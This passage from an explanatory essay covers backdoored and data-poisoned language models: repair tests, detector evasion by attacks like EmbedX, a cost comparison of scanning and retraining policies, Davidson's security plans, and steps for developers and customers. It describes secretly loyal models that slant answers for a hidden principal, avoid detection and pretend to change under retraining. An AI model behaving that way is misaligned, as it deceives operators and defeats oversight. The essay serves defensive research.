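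Fu and Gao then trained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR returned to between 92% and 100% for most of the repairs they tested, including NEEDLE, whose designers had not reported such a test. A clean model trained on the same examples was still at 0% after one pass, so the repaired adapters had evidently kept part of the backdoor. After two passes the clean model also reached 100%, so a test of that length would not have shown whether any of the backdoor had survived the repair. Fu and Gao's improved repair stayed at 0% after the first pass and rose to about 43% after the second.

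This shows that researchers can learn little from an attack success rate of zero about what is left in the weights, even when they have the trigger. It doesn't mean that the repaired adapters were dangerous as they stood. Someone has to get the poisoned examples into later training, and an attacker who can do that can backdoor a clean model almost as easily.

Retraining may also destroy evidence. It changes the weights that a scanner would examine, and may stop the model from leaking its poisoned data or producing the payload that an investigator needs for tracing. Keeping a copy of the original weights easily solves this problem.

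Some attacks resist both approaches. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, EmbedX, the attack that weakened BEEAR, evaded the prompt detector BEAT. It also survived two repairs that don't use the trigger, one that prunes weights and one that restricts the directions in which fine-tuning can change them.

### An invented example with 10,000 models

The choice also depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose a company uses 10,000 models, 10 of which are backdoored, and its scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The scanner would flag 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor.

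Suppose also that retraining removes 80% of backdoors, and that a scan costs $10, retraining and retesting a model costs $100, and replacing it with one known to be clean costs $1,000. The table compares three policies, with costs calculated for a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors. The last column shows what happens if attackers have learned to evade the scanner and it catches only 20%.

| Policy | Total cost | Backdoors left, scanner catches 90% | Backdoors left, scanner catches 20% |
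|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every model | $1,000,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Scan all, retrain those flagged | $110,900 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Scan all, replace those flagged | $209,000 | 1 | 8 |

With the good scanner, replacing the flagged models is cheaper and safer than retraining everything. Most of the replaced models are clean, but the company doesn't need to know which. Retraining every model would also risk damaging the 9,990 clean ones. If it noticeably damaged 2% of them, that would be about 200 models, twice as many as the scanner wrongly flags.

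With the poor scanner, retraining everything leaves 2 working backdoors, compared with 8 after scanning and replacing. Retraining costs about $800,000 more, or roughly $133,000 for each additional backdoor removed. The extra expense is well justified for models that control a bank's payments, but not for models that suggest recipes.

A second test could shrink the list of flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were unrelated, about 8 backdoored models and 1 clean one would fail both. But mistakes are often related, because one unusual fine-tuning run can make a clean model look odd to several detectors. An early version of Khilar's method flagged 2 of 6 clean models that had a different training recipe from the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes reduced this to none.

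Nobody has measured a false-positive rate as low as 1% for language models in general, and the published tests include too few clean models to establish one. Rates for prompt filters aren't directly comparable. In their work on masked diffusion models, Wang and colleagues found that a filter flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of ordinary prompts on clean models. Such a filter burdens the users of a clean model every day, while unnecessary retraining does so once.

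### Davidson's plans for a company that trains its own models

A company can improve its position by changing what it secures and records. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note that Tom Davidson published in January 2026, distinguishes three situations:

| Plan | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Audits the trained model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
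|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Under Plan A, auditors have the most evidence for identifying a backdoor, because they can search the data as well as the model. Under Plan B, poison may have entered without leaving a record, so removing an unknown backdoor becomes more important. Under Plan C, neither approach is enough, because an attacker can wait until the audit is over and then replace the model. Davidson suspected that leading AI companies were at Plan C.

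Davidson suggested devoting about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan A is the better long-term solution, but companies may not have built the necessary records if very capable AI arrives within a few years. Plan C gets little because better machine learning methods can't stop someone from swapping the model.

The note also proposes experiments for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's password (a secret trigger). In one, the defender trains about ten other passwords into the model, trains them out again, and tests whether the attacker's password has stopped working too. In another, the defender plants passwords for bad behaviour together with a "master password" that overrides them, then puts the master password into every prompt and hopes that it overrides the attacker's as well. Both rely on the defender training the model after the attacker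 has finished. Davidson reports no results for either.

Experiments with planted triggers on small models give the first proposal some support. However, MB-Defense worked with four planted triggers and backfired with six, so using ten would need testing first. The payloads in those experiments were also simple insults and refusals, whereas Davidson is mainly worried about passwords that make a capable model work for the attacker.

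Like the harmless trigger in P2P, the master password would have to be present every time the model runs. In one of Davidson's scenarios, an insider inserts the attacker's password into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. That insider could presumably delete the master password too.

### Loyalty without a fixed trigger

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Some secret loyalties are activated by a password, but others would have none, and the model would judge when it could help the principal without being detected. So far, researchers have trained only narrower versions, such as models that favoured one politician under specific conditions.

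A model with a broader loyalty would have no trigger for an auditor to recover. It might slant one report on trade sanctions and write the next one honestly because a specialist was going to check it. The auditor couldn't confirm a suspicion by inserting a string into a set of prompts and counting the payloads, because the payload would also vary.

Behavioural training has a similar problem, because a question about sanctions has no clean version that leaves out sanctions. The defender would need another standard of normal behaviour, such as the model's answers about a comparable country. Planted passwords might not help either, because learning to ignore a password is different from giving up a goal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers will train models to protect their loyalty during later training, including by pretending to have changed. If so,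 retraining could teach a model to look impartial in the situations it was trained on.

According to the same essay, defenders have an advantage because the number of plausible principals is limited. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. At 1,000 conversations per candidate, as in the earlier calculation for 50 politicians, testing 25 candidates would require 25,000 conversations and testing 2,000 would require two million. An automated auditor could hold that many, but they would be useful only if they covered the conditions that activate the loyalty. In January, Davidson guessed that audits based on a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger later found that such audits mostly missed the narrow loyalties they tested.

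Another option is to have models from different companies check each other's work. A loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to be in a competitor's model, unless the same attacker got into both. This could expose a slanted report without anyone finding a trigger, although two models without planted loyalties can also disagree about sanctions.

### Decisions for a developer

A developer's first decisions come before training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where data came from and how it was changed. They also recommend storing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and signed copies of the model from each stage of training. To check that a data filter works, the developer can add known malicious samples to the data and see whether the filter removes them.

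These records matter because even a very accurate filter misses some poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set. This assumes that 250 poisoned documents are still enough at that size, which nobody has tested.

If the developer later finds a backdoor, the next step is to preserve the model, data and logs, and switch users to a version that predates the poison. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends such a switch, followed by a search for the root cause and retraining from a trusted starting point. Retraining is the cleanest solution if the developer can afford it, but if the poison entered early in pretraining, it could mean repeating most of an extremely expensive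 run. In that case, the developer can fall back on a repair aimed at the known trigger, plus broader training in case there are other backdoors.

### Decisions for someone who downloads the weights

A downloader has fewer records but can still do things in a sensible order:

1. Save an untouched copy of the files and their hashes before changing anything. DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook* gives similar advice for a model already in use, and adds the system prompt and sampling settings, without which an investigator may not be able to reproduce the payload.
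2. Check whether the model is replaceable. If the suspicious part is an adapter on a trusted public model, the simplest repair is to delete the adapter.
3. Scan the model, and compare it with the model it was made from if that is available. An odd result is reason enough to reject a replaceable model, but a clean result doesn't show that it is safe.
4. If the model is worth keeping, finish any ordinary fine-tuning before attempting a repair. Use the exact trigger if the scan found it. Otherwise, retrain against planted triggers, and keep at least one of them out of the repair for testing.
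5. Compare the repaired model with the untouched copy on each important task. If it has lost too much ability, go back to the copy and try a different repair or a different model.
6. Limit what the model can do without approval, and don't train it further on data from strangers, since a few poisoned examples may be enough to revive a backdoor.

For a low-stakes use, the downloader might stop after the scan. For an agent that can move money or change software, skipping the repair because the scan found nothing would rely too much on the scanner.

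### Decisions for a customer who sees only the answers

A customer can't keep the weights, so their records are the only evidence they control. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to plan what to log, because evidence of an AI incident can disappear. A useful record includes the full prompt, any documents the model read, the answer, the date and the model version. If the provider updates the model the next day, the customer may be unable to reproduce the problem.

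The customer must next decide how much to let the model do. They can filter prompts, require approval for risky actions and run the model in an isolated environment. For important work, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another. If an answer looks like a payload, the customer should stop using the model for that task and send the provider the complete record. The provider can then try to trace the cause, but the customer will have to trust the provider's account of any repair.
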